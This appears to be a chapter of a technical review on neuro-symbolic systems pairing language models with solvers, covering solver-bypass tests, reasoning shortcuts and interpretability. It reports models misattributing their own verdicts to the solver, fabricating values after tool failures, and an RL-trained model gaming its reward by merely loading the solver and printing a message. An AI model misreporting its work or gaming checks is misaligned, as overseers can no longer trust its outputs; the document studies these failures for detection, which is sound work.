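All five models scored higher when they reasoned over the formulas themselves than when Z3 did, though DeepSeek and GPT-OSS scored highest without formulas. A system that always answered "neutral" would score 48%.

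Wang and colleagues use the term *scope laundering* for cases where the model presents a verdict as the solver's, but Z3 gives a different one for the same formulas. Typically the model reports entailment or contradiction and Z3 returns neutral. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding unusable programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. These rates don't count cases where the model ran nothing and its verdict happened to match Z3's.

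The paper is inconsistent about the size of its dataset. It describes 400 relabelled examples, and 610 after the researchers added variants, but its label totals (153 entailment, 52 contradiction and 295 neutral) add up to 500. Most of the figures would fit if the researchers had relabelled 500 examples and added 110 variants, none of them neutral, because 295 out of 610 is 48%. Even then, a reported error rate of 0.18% matches none of these sizes, since one example in 610 is 0.16% and one in 500 is 0.20%. The percentages therefore can't be reliably converted into numbers of contracts.

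### Why the less faithful arrangement scored higher

For DeepSeek, much of the gap between the two arrangements comes from programs that gave no usable verdict. Counting only the programs that gave one raises its Z3 score from 45.3% to 59.3%, which closes 14 of the 19 points. The comparison is rough because the clauses with usable verdicts may have been easier.

None of Claude's programs were unusable, so its gap needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues point to unstated assumptions. In one example, a clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", and the claim is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. Most readers would accept the claim, since speaking is a way of disclosing something. Z3 can't make that connection without a formula for it, so it returns neutral if the formula is missing. A language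 model can supply the connection from its general knowledge.

But this explains a higher score only if answers based on such assumptions match the labels, and the researchers had relabelled the data to a strict standard. They changed 71 labels from entailment to neutral and only 14 from neutral to entailment. They labelled the verbal example neutral, so a model that supplies the missing connection loses a point. Supplying a connection improves the score only if the clause itself states it and the translation dropped it.

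Qwen's results fit the explanation fairly well. When Qwen reasoned over the formulas itself, it called 9.6% of the examples neutral when the label was entailment, compared with 14.9% for Z3. It made the opposite mistake in 15.4% of the examples, compared with 12.6% for Z3. Supplying connections therefore removed more errors than it added.

Claude's results are harder to interpret because the paper's figures conflict. The errors it lists by type add up to 12.0% for Z3 and 19.8% for Claude reasoning over the formulas. Those totals imply accuracies of 88.0% and 80.2%, which reverses the ranking in the table, where Claude leads by 8.5 points. Claude's lead is therefore weak evidence that reasoning over the formulas is more accurate than running them.

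### Is "neutral" an error?

People also disagree about which assumptions a reader may make. The two annotators chose the same label for 81.0% of the examples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.627. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.49, since (0.81 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) is about 0.63. Most of the disagreements were between entailment and neutral, and a logician settled them. Some of the "errors" in this experiment are therefore cases that trained people also disagreed on.

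Whether the solver's "neutral" is an error depends on what caused it:

| Cause | Is it an error? | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The clause does not address the claim | No | Report that the clause does not settle the question |
| The claim needs an assumption that the clause does not state | No | Ask a lawyer whether the assumption is acceptable |
| The translation dropped something that the clause states | Yes, in the translation | Correct the formulas |

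A "neutral" answer can be useful to a lawyer when a claim depends on a missing assumption. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the claim is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The claim follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer who sees "neutral" knows to look for that statement, but could miss the need for it if the model answered "entailment".

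The word "neutral" doesn't show which of the three causes applies. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the verdict, then showing these to a lawyer. This also means that the language model, which sometimes invents assumptions, doesn't make the decision. For example, the translation of a clause about returning materials on request included rules, not mentioned in the clause, about obligations surviving the agreement.

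### How often models disregard a tool's result

Studies from 2026 report very different rates, mainly because they test different situations. Soni gave 19 models 750 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, where a tool returned a value that contradicted what the model was likely to remember. Two Qwen models called the tool but did not use its result in only 0.67% of tasks, the lowest rate, while Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, at 30.43%, and 17 of the 19 models were below 6%. Skipping the tool altogether was more common, at 12% to 29%.

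In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 300 calculations and secretly changed the numbers that a code executor returned. When the change was between 1% and 100%, the final answer followed the changed number in 35.5% of cases on average. Rates for individual models ranged from 4.9% to 60.4%. With larger changes, the average fell to 24.5%.

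The models could often do these calculations without the tool, averaging 85.3% accuracy. In Soni's tasks, the models had no way to work out the value. A low rate in the calculation test therefore doesn't show that a model would also disregard a result it couldn't check.

Yang and colleagues count it as a failure when a system follows a changed number, because the user receives a wrong answer. For an engineer testing a split system, the same behaviour is evidence that the answer depends on the solver's output. A high rate of following changed numbers therefore suggests that the reported answers come from the solver, but also that the solver's errors are likely to reach the user.

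### The replaced-result test

The first step is the log check described earlier, which compares each reported answer with the solver's output. It should ignore differences in format, such as "48" and "48 watermelons". The software that runs the solver has to write the log, because a model can invent an output. A record that the solver ran is not enough. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that checks only whether a tool ran, so it misses a run that uses the tool on the wrong document.

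A reported answer that matches the solver's output may not have come from the solver, because the model may have reached the same value independently. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Breaking the Chain*, where models predicted a program's output from a written trace of its steps. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time, but when the researchers also changed a value in each trace, its answers matched both the original and the changed trace only 16% of the time.

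The replaced-result test applies the same idea to the solver's output:

1. Make a test copy of the system, with software between the solver and the model.
2. Run each problem normally and record the answer.
3. Run it again, but replace the solver's result with a different, plausible value, such as 53 instead of 48.
4. Count how often the final answer follows the replacement.

Removing the solver's result would be less informative. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) points out that information appears to have no influence if it supports an answer the model would give anyway.

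The replacement has to arrive as a tool result. In six of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, the answer followed a wrong number in 40.2% of cases when the code executor returned it, but in only 1.8% when it appeared as information from the user.

If a test alters the solver's result, repeated calls should return the same altered result. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, changed at most one result per trial, so a model that repeated its call received the true value. In one set-up, 11 of 55 trials included such a repeat. They also excluded 27 of 248 trials, in which the model never called the altered tool. A test for bypassing should count such trials separately, because a model that never calls the solver may be bypassing it.

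Here is an invented result for 200 trials:

| What happened | Trials | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not call the solver | 12 | It worked out the answer itself |
| The answer followed the replacement | 141 | It used the solver's output |
| The model questioned the value or ran another check | 19 | It noticed a problem |
| The model gave the original answer without comment | 22 | It used its own answer |
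| The model gave some other answer | 6 | Unclear without reading the log |

The replacement reached the model in 188 of 200 trials, and the answer followed it in 141 of those 188, or 75%. The true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 81%. The bypass rate across all 200 trials is 29.5% if the 59 trials where the answer didn't follow the replacement all count as bypasses, and 17% if only the 12 without a call and the 22 silent answers count.

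The 19 trials in which the model questioned the value should not count against it. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to evaluate 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3 and received 88/5 from the solver. It calculated 16, flagged the result as incorrect, repeated the call, received 16 and submitted that. This is the right response to a faulty solver. If most of the 19 challenges came from absurd replacements, such as a negative number of watermelons, the model was reading and checking the solver's results.

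In the 22 silent answers, the model may have calculated the answer itself only because the replacement looked wrong, and it may still rely on the solver in ordinary use. Testing it on problems too long to solve unaided reduces this uncertainty. The engineer should also check how often the model disputes the solver's result in normal runs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, but also in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

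A model can also use the replacement result in its answer while doubting it. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in trials where the answer followed a number that had been changed in the code executor's output. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these trials and stated the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all the models' web searches and calculations, only 4.2% of the final answers that used a changed result warned the user. A system that reports the solver's output should also tell the user about such doubts.

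### Searching programs for the answer

A program that contains only `print(48)` would pass the replaced-result test, because the software would change the output from 48 to 53 and the model would report 53. So the engineer also has to check whether the program computed anything, starting by searching it for constants equal to the answer.

If the answer appears in the program's text, the model may have worked it out without the solver, but the number may also be a legitimate input. For example, if the question asks for the larger of the two watermelon harvests, `print(max(37, 11))` contains the answer, 37, because it is one of the harvests. Rerunning the program on new values, as with constants copied from the question, can show whether the program computes the answer or just repeats it. Searching for the answer can also miss a bypass, because a model that has already worked out 48 can write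 `print(6 * 8)`, which doesn't contain 48.

*Solver-Like Behavior* also found subtler forms. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 used something from the model's own answer. Suppose a program has to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. The model's own answer, reached beforehand, is Ann, Bob, Cy.

| What the program does | Programs in the study |
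|---|---|
| Prints the finished order | 47 |
| Puts Ann in chair 1, then searches for the rest | 88 |
| Searches every order, but tries the model's answer first | 28 |

Searching for the complete answer would find only programs like those in the first row. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote 40 of those 47 programs in Python for one dataset about planning meetings.

A program that just prints the answer the model has already worked out repeats any mistake in it. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it were correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched for an answer independently. When the model's answer was right, all 26 programs that printed it passed the check on their output.

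### Preventing a bypass

Developers can hide the values from the model to make it harder for the model to work out the answer itself. In *Solver-Like Behavior*, the model saw placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1` in scheduling problems, and the program received the real values only when it ran. This cut the text the model spent solving the problem by 97%, whereas warnings in the prompt cut such text by only 15% to 23% across all the tasks. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points when the values were hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding values works only if the developer can separate them from the rest of the problem, which is easy for meeting times but probably much harder for contract clauses.

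The developer can also have ordinary software copy the solver's output into the final answer, so the model can't change it. When Somov and colleagues took a tool's output as the answer, the difference in consistency before and after their edits fell below 3 points in most model-dataset combinations. The model can still send the tool the wrong input, and some of the smaller models did.

The model can copy the solver's output only if the solver returns a usable result. The bus program described earlier ran without an error but returned `None`, and a model writing the final answer might supply its own number instead. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of its responses, the model either stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for not answering. The rate was 0% when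 the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but blanked out the value. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%. In a split system, the software around the solver can mark an empty result as an error before the model sees it.

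## When symbols do not mean what their names say

Most of the language components described so far had already learned from large amounts of text how people use words such as "watermelon". Other split systems train their neural component from scratch, usually to recognize things in images. The only feedback it gets is whether the solver's final answer was right, so it can learn to produce symbols that lead to right answers but don't mean what their names suggest.

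### A car that stops for the wrong reason

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. A neural network processes an image of the road and sets two yes/no symbols, `pedestrian` and `red_light`. A fixed rule then stops the car if either symbol is on. The training images are labelled only "stop" or "go", so the labels don't show which images contain a pedestrian.

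Suppose the network turns on `red_light` for pedestrians as well as for red lights, and never turns on `pedestrian`. Later, someone reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road.

| On the road | Symbol turned on | Car, everyday rule | Ambulance, emergency rule | Right action for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
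| Nothing | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | `red_light` | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | `red_light` | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | `red_light` | Stop | Go | Stop |

The car always does the right thing, so more training on the same labels would not correct the network. But when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation cites a red light that isn't there. The ambulance drives at the pedestrian, although its rule is correct and the solver applies it correctly. The fault was in the network from the start, but it caused no wrong driving decision for an engineer to investigate until the rule changed.

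### Defining and counting reasoning shortcuts

Researchers call named properties such as `pedestrian` *concepts*. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2025 survey revised in August 2026, define a *reasoning shortcut* as a map from true concepts to learned ones that gets every training label right without being the intended map. In the simplest case, let *g* be the true concepts in a scene, α(*g*) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if:

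- β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data
- α(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one possible *g*

With two yes/no concepts, a scene has four possible pairs of true values. For each true pair, this table shows how many pairs the network could report without changing the car's action.

| True pair (pedestrian, red light) | Right action | Pairs that give the same action |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | Go | 1 |
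| no, yes | Stop | 3 |
| yes, no | Stop | 3 |
| yes, yes | Stop | 3 |

Of the 256 possible maps, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 preserve every label. One is the intended map, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. Collecting more images of the same kind would not remove any of the shortcuts, because all 26 remain even when the training data include all four pairs.

The number of maps that preserve every label grows quickly, because *M* combinations of concepts that lead to the same answer contribute a factor of *M* to the power *M*. Suppose a third concept represents green lights, and the car goes only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations now mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps preserve every label.

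*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) suggests treating two shortcuts as a single failure when a symmetry of the rules turns one into the other. For example, the everyday rule treats `pedestrian` and `red_light` alike, so a network that turns on `pedestrian` for everything mirrors one that turns on `red_light` for everything. But the emergency rule treats the two symbols differently, so the first network would only make the ambulance wait at red lights, while the second would make it drive at pedestrians.

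Only the intended map remains if each concept has its own input and its own function. Suppose one function predicts `pedestrian` from a picture of the crossing, and another predicts `red_light` from a picture of the traffic light. With no pedestrian and no red light, the car has to go, so both functions must output "no". When there is only a pedestrian, the second function still outputs "no", so the first must output "yes" to stop the car. By the same argument, the second function must output "yes" when there is only a red light.

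Separate inputs do not always rule out shortcuts. If the rule is to check whether two bits differ, a function that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gives the right answer. This shortcut fails when the rule is to check whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, because flipping all three changes the answer.

### Four causes

The definition contains four things that a developer can change. The first is the rule, or knowledge. If the answer were the number 2*a* + *b* instead of "*a* or *b*", each pair of concepts would give a different answer and there would be no shortcuts. A network can even satisfy a loose rule trivially. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian cannot violate "if there is a pedestrian, stop". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this problem separately.

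Whether a network can learn a reasoning shortcut also depends on the training data. Researchers often study these shortcuts with pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The survey by Marconato and colleagues considers a training set with two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the intended reading.

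A third cause is the learning objective, meaning what the training rewards. Another shortcut for the same two sums reads both 2 and 5 as 4. If the network also has to redraw each image from the symbol it reported, this shortcut fails, because the symbol 4 does not determine whether to draw a 2 or a 5. The shortcut in the previous paragraph would still work, since it gives each digit a different symbol.

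The last cause is the family of maps the network can learn. A network that processes both digits together can make its reading of one depend on the other, which a network that reads each digit separately cannot do. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that reads every pair that sums to 10 as 8 and 2, without learning to recognize the digits.

### Finding reasoning shortcuts

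Test accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut if the test uses the same rule and the same combinations of concepts as the training data, because the shortcut by definition gives the right answer for all those combinations. A test can expose the shortcut only by including new combinations, checking the concepts themselves or changing the rule.

The most direct check is to have people label the concepts in a sample of inputs and compare their labels with the network's. A table of true and predicted concepts shows which concepts the network confuses. A simpler measure, called concept collapse, estimates how much the network merges different concepts into one. It would detect the network that uses `red_light` for everything, but not one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, because that network still separates the two digits.

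A developer who has no concept labels can train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. If all the networks give the right answers but predict different concepts for the same input, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. The survey describes a tool, countrss, which turns the definition into a logical formula and estimates how many maps satisfy it. The tool assumes the network reads each concept separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

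In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) instead ask whether a task has any shortcuts. They prove that this question is coNP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly for every large set of rules. They also show that checking for swaps is not enough. Even if no two values can trade places, a longer cycle, such as reading 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1, may still preserve every answer.

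A developer can check for misread symbols by changing the rule the solver applies, which requires new answers but no concept labels. For example, a network that reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 leads to the right sum, but if the solver multiplies the digits instead, it returns 18 rather than 20. The developer has to choose the second rule carefully, because some misreadings give correct answers under both rules.

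A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets the right sums and products for the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), since neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the numbers. The survey uses these pairs as an example but incorrectly states that only the intended reading gets both the sums and the products right. Asking whether the first digit is larger than the second would expose the swap.

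### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | People to label many inputs, in the worst case every combination of concepts | The network may still misread unlabelled combinations |
| Compare inputs with a few labelled examples of each concept | A small labelled set | Examples of one concept may not resemble each other |
| Train on several rules at once | Answers for every rule | A shortcut may satisfy all the rules |
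| Add constraints to the rule | An expert | Some rules, such as addition, cannot change |
| Read each object separately | A way to isolate the objects | Some shortcuts remain, such as flipped bits |
| Redraw the input from the concepts | An extra network | Swapped concepts remain, and street scenes are hard to redraw |
| Encourage the network to use all the concepts | Very little | It may use them with the wrong meanings |

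In a 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues tested several of these remedies with three methods for combining a network with logical rules. The first tasks were adding two handwritten digits and deciding whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s, and the training data included every combination of inputs. Among runs that fitted the data almost perfectly, 83% to 100% learned a shortcut when the network processed all the inputs together, and none did when it processed each input separately.

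Separate reading was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In the next experiment, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 100 is perfect. The last two columns show results with concept labels, redrawing and encouragement to use all the concepts.

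| Method | Answers, no extra remedy | Concepts, no extra remedy | Answers, three remedies | Concepts, three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Networks trained with Semantic Loss gave almost perfect answers but misread nearly every digit. Concept labels alone raised the method's concept score only to 21.5 and barely improved the other two methods' scores, so there were evidently too few labels to determine what the symbols meant.

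Training on two rules worked better on a smaller task with three pairs of digits. All three methods had concept scores of 0.0 when the networks learned only sums, and between 98.3 and 99.8 when they learned sums and products together.

The problem also appeared in real driving scenes, where DeepProbLog had to choose among four actions using 21 concepts.

| Training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
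|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with encouragement to use all the concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, concept labels and encouragement | 68.3 | 61.7 |

A developer who compared only the action scores would choose one of the systems with worse concept scores. But even a network trained only on concept labels scored just 60.3 on concepts, so some of the errors come from concepts that were hard to recognize or badly labelled rather than from shortcuts.

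Researchers have recently looked for remedies that need fewer labels. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) trains only on final answers but adds a preference for concepts that fit an ontology, a formal description of how the concepts are related.

If a shortcut cannot be removed, the system can at least report low confidence in the affected concepts. The bears method trains five to ten networks to learn different shortcuts and averages their outputs. The networks' outputs differ for pedestrians and red lights but match for green lights, so a user can see which symbols to distrust.

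A single network often cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because many designs give each concept an independent probability. Suppose the rule tests whether two bits differ, and the true bits are 1 and 0. If training cannot distinguish (1, 0) from the flipped reading (0, 1), the network should give each pair a probability of 0.5. But if each bit has an independent probability of 0.5, all four pairs get a probability of 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer.

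Renaming the symbols after training takes less work, but it works only if the network uses different symbols for different concepts. If it uses `red_light` for both pedestrians and red lights, renaming that symbol cannot separate them.

### How far this carries over to language

Most of this evidence comes from images and networks trained from scratch. For language, the oldest evidence concerns a related fault. A parser trained only on questions and answers can learn *spurious programs*, which give the right answer for the wrong reason. One example is Liang's expression for the largest prime below 8, described earlier, in which the symbols keep their usual meanings but the expression is wrong. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, call spurious programs the main challenge of this kind of training.

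Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, found wrong symbols in a system that reads a story and works out how two people in it are related. They compared components trained on final answers with pretrained models that were only prompted. In every case where the trained system was right and the prompted one was wrong, the trained component had failed to extract the correct facts. In one case, its output included a fact that was not in the story, that Benjamin was the son of Timothy, and this led to the right answer.

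These cases are a selected group, and the prompted system was 39 percentage points more accurate on the task overall. The cause also differed from that in the driving example. In the Benjamin case, the program's rules were incomplete and could not derive the answer from the correct facts, so the component had to supply a false fact to get the answer. Stein and colleagues call this *symbol hallucination*, a term that covers both faulty programs and reasoning shortcuts.

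In their survey, Marconato and colleagues treat the connection with large language models mainly as an open question. They expect pretraining to act like some of the remedies, because a model that has to match huge numbers of images with captions probably needs to keep basic concepts such as colour and shape apart. But they cite studies in which pretrained models failed to identify basic visual concepts. The survey attributes symbol hallucination to prompted language models, citing another paper by Stein and colleagues, whereas *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning* reports it in components trained on answers. It is unknown whether language models learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and Marconato and colleagues expect that the theory will have to be extended to cover these models.

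Some researchers also use "reasoning shortcut" for a different fault. The survey's example is a question that asks which city in the Orange Free State was the birthplace of the author of *The Lord of the Rings*. A model can answer "Bloemfontein" by matching the words "Orange Free State", without identifying Tolkien as the author. This fault is closer to the numeral-based shortcuts described earlier, since no symbol has changed its meaning.

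Reinforcement learning could bring the original problem back, because it often rewards a pretrained translator mainly for the final answer. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) describes a translator whose reward depends only on the format of its output and whether the solver's result matches the expected one. Suppose a problem limits an order to 100 items, but the cheapest order has 40. A translation that left out the limit would give the same result and earn the full reward.

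The best recent evidence comes from *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-9B to translate logic puzzles for a solver. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The full reward included a point for writing a formula logically equivalent to a reference. The table shows the effect of removing that point while keeping the rewards for the right answer, the format and a program that runs.

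| Training | Right answers | Formulas equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| With the formula reward | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Without the formula reward | 91.2% | 80.6% |

Without the formula reward, the gap between right answers and right formulas grew from 3.2 to 10.6 points. Such a gap can easily arise on yes-or-no questions, because many wrong formulas still give the right answer. Mistranslation accounts for only part of the gap, though. Some of the model's programs bypassed the solver by only loading it and printing a message, which earned the reward for a program that runs.

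The experiment also doesn't show that any symbol changed its meaning, because the puzzles came with a list of what each variable stood for. Bortolotti and colleagues likewise gave their models the name and meaning of every variable, so their benchmark tests the rules models write, not the meanings of the symbols. They found that errors in those rules sometimes had little effect on the final predictions, which is another reason not to judge a translation by the answers it leads to.

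The claim that symbols could change their meanings in a language component is therefore an inference. Suppose a bank trains a translator only on questions about the total in a customer's savings and current accounts. If the translator swapped the variables `savings` and `current`, every total would still be right. A pretrained model would probably keep the usual meanings, but the reward would not correct a swap. SyReLM's intermediate rewards would not help either, since they do not depend on what the variables mean.

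Work on spurious programs offers some remedies. In the data used by *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017), each true-or-false sentence appears with four different images. Training rewards a program only if it is right for all four, which cuts the chance of success by guessing from 1/2 to 1/16. Gupta and colleagues favour programs that translate the same phrase in the same way across related sentences. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) runs candidate programs and discards those whose results differ greatly from the majority's.

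A developer could adapt the first method by running each program on several sets of numbers and rewarding it only if every result is right. This would catch copied constants and most wrong formulas, but not the swapped accounts, because their total is the same in either order. To catch the swap, the training would also need questions whose answers depend on which account is which, such as how much more the customer has in savings than in the current account.

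## How diagnosis compares in a model that is not split

How much the split helps with diagnosis depends on what an engineer could find out without it. Suppose an undivided model answers the watermelon problem with 78. It may have counted the pumpkins, or it may have chosen 37 + 11 and miscalculated. The engineer has no formal expression to check, but can still test the two skills with separate tasks.

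### Testing the two skills separately

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with school word problems. The table shows its four tasks for a problem about Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes.

| Task | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | The word problem | 10 |
| Forming the expression with numbers | The word problem | 12 × (50/60) |
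| Forming the expression with symbols | The same problem with $*x* an hour and *y* minutes | *x* × (*y*/60) |
| Calculating | 12 × (50/60) | 10 |

The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. The problems came from GSM8K, where each takes two to eight steps, and SVAMP, where each takes one. In one set of runs the models answered directly, and in another they reasoned in writing before answering.

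Calculation was the limiting skill on GSM8K when the models did not reason in writing. Every model made more mistakes calculating than forming expressions. Llama 3 8B wrote the right symbolic expression for 45.7% of the problems, and Qwen 2.5 32B for 76.8%. The next table shows how many percentage points each score rose when the models reasoned in writing.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Average |
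|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Calculating | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Expression with symbols | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Written reasoning mainly improved calculation. Llama gained 64.8 points on that task, so it scored at most 35.2% without it. By the same subtraction, Qwen 32B scored at most 41.8%. Sprague et al. (2025) also found in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that much of the benefit of written reasoning comes from carrying out symbolic steps, and that a symbolic solver does this better.

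However, the comparison between the two skills isn't quite even. A language model runs through all its layers once for each token it writes, so it gets several runs to write `12 * (50/60)` but only one or two to write `10`. The low calculation scores therefore show that these models couldn't do several steps of arithmetic at once, which is a narrower weakness than being bad at arithmetic. On SVAMP, where one operation is enough, even the smallest models calculated well, often better than they formed expressions.

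GPT-4o-mini also marked the symbolic expressions imperfectly. It judged whether each one was equivalent to the reference, and it agreed with people on 94% of 120 samples. But an example in its instructions wrongly presented *xz*((1 − *y*)/100) and *xz* − (*y*/100)*xz* as equivalent. With *x* = *z* = 1 and *y* = 20, the first gives −0.19 and the second gives 0.8. Trying a few random values, as described earlier for formulas, would have caught this mistake. Marking errors on about 6% of expressions could matter for Llama, whose two skills may differ by only about 10 points, but not for Qwen 32B, where the gap is at least 35.

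The limiting skill changes again when the text is harder to interpret. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, rewrote competition problems as realistic stories. In one story, a gear's rotation time is adjustable but "must not exceed six rotations per minute", so each rotation must take at least 10 seconds. DeepSeek R1 missed this condition. The researchers had GPT-5 sort the errors that three reasoning models made on rewritten problems after solving the originals. About 80% of these errors came from setting up the mathematical problem incorrectly.

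Testing formulation as a separate task shows whether an undivided model can formulate a problem when asked, but not which formulation it used to reach its answer. When GPT-5 solved one of the rewritten problems, it also stated the underlying mathematical problem correctly 85.6% of the time. Cao and colleagues asked for the formulation and the solution in separate runs, so in the other 14.4% of cases GPT-5 may still have understood the problem correctly in the run that produced the answer. In a split system, the engineer can read the expression that the solver used.

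### Looking inside the model

To find out whether models form an expression when nobody asks for one, Cheng and colleagues examined their internal activity. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another and measures how the answer changes. It resembles component substitution, with layers in place of components:

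1. Run the model on a problem that needs 5 + 3 and save the activations.
2. Run it on a problem that needs 11 − 7.
3. Run the second problem again, but at one layer, replace the activations at the last position in the text with the saved ones.
4. Check which answers have become more likely.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

| Layer copied | Answer that becomes more likely | What the copied activations contain |
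|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 | 18, from 11 + 7 | The operation, without its numbers |
| 15 or 16 | 8, from 5 + 3 | The operation and its numbers |
| 18 | 8, now almost certain | Everything needed for the result |

The 18 is the most informative result because it is not the answer to either problem. The model must have combined the addition from one problem with the numbers from the other. So in these problems, the model forms the expression before it calculates. The two Qwen models the researchers examined followed the same order, at later layers.

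Copying activations from a problem with letters to one with numbers also worked. When the researchers copied them from a problem whose answer was *x* − *y* into one that needed 5 + 3, the model favoured 2 over 8. It evidently represents subtraction similarly in both kinds of problem.

The problems were simple, mostly with one operation and with numbers no larger than 50. The paired texts differed in phrases such as "get more" and "give away", so a model that chose addition whenever it saw "get" could produce the same results. Patching showed where the operation appeared in the model, but not which rule selected it.

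In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied longer problems and included runs with written reasoning. They found four stages in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. By layer 22, the model has dropped names and other story details. By layer 36 it has chosen the operations, at layer 40 it brings in the numbers, and the remaining layers calculate.

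They used these stages to study irrelevant clauses like the one about the small kiwis. For each problem the model got wrong, they prepared a version in which the same number appeared in a harmless description. Copying the harmless version's activations into the original question restored the right answer's probability almost completely up to layer 22, but hardly at all by layer 36. The clause therefore caused the error while the model was choosing operations. A split system would show the same failure as a wrong formula, without showing where in the model it arose.

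The researchers then narrowed the location to 297 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. Switching these heads off cut accuracy from 100% to 2% on problems the model had solved, while switching off 297 random heads in other layers left it at 98%. Doubling the output of 134 of the heads, which push the model away from using the irrelevant clause, corrected 51% of the wrong answers.

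That doesn't mean the 134 heads alone control the failure. Doubling a similar number of random heads corrected 19% of the answers, and doubling the heads that push towards using the clause corrected 33%. Qu and Gomes warn against treating their scores as proof of which heads cause the failure.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

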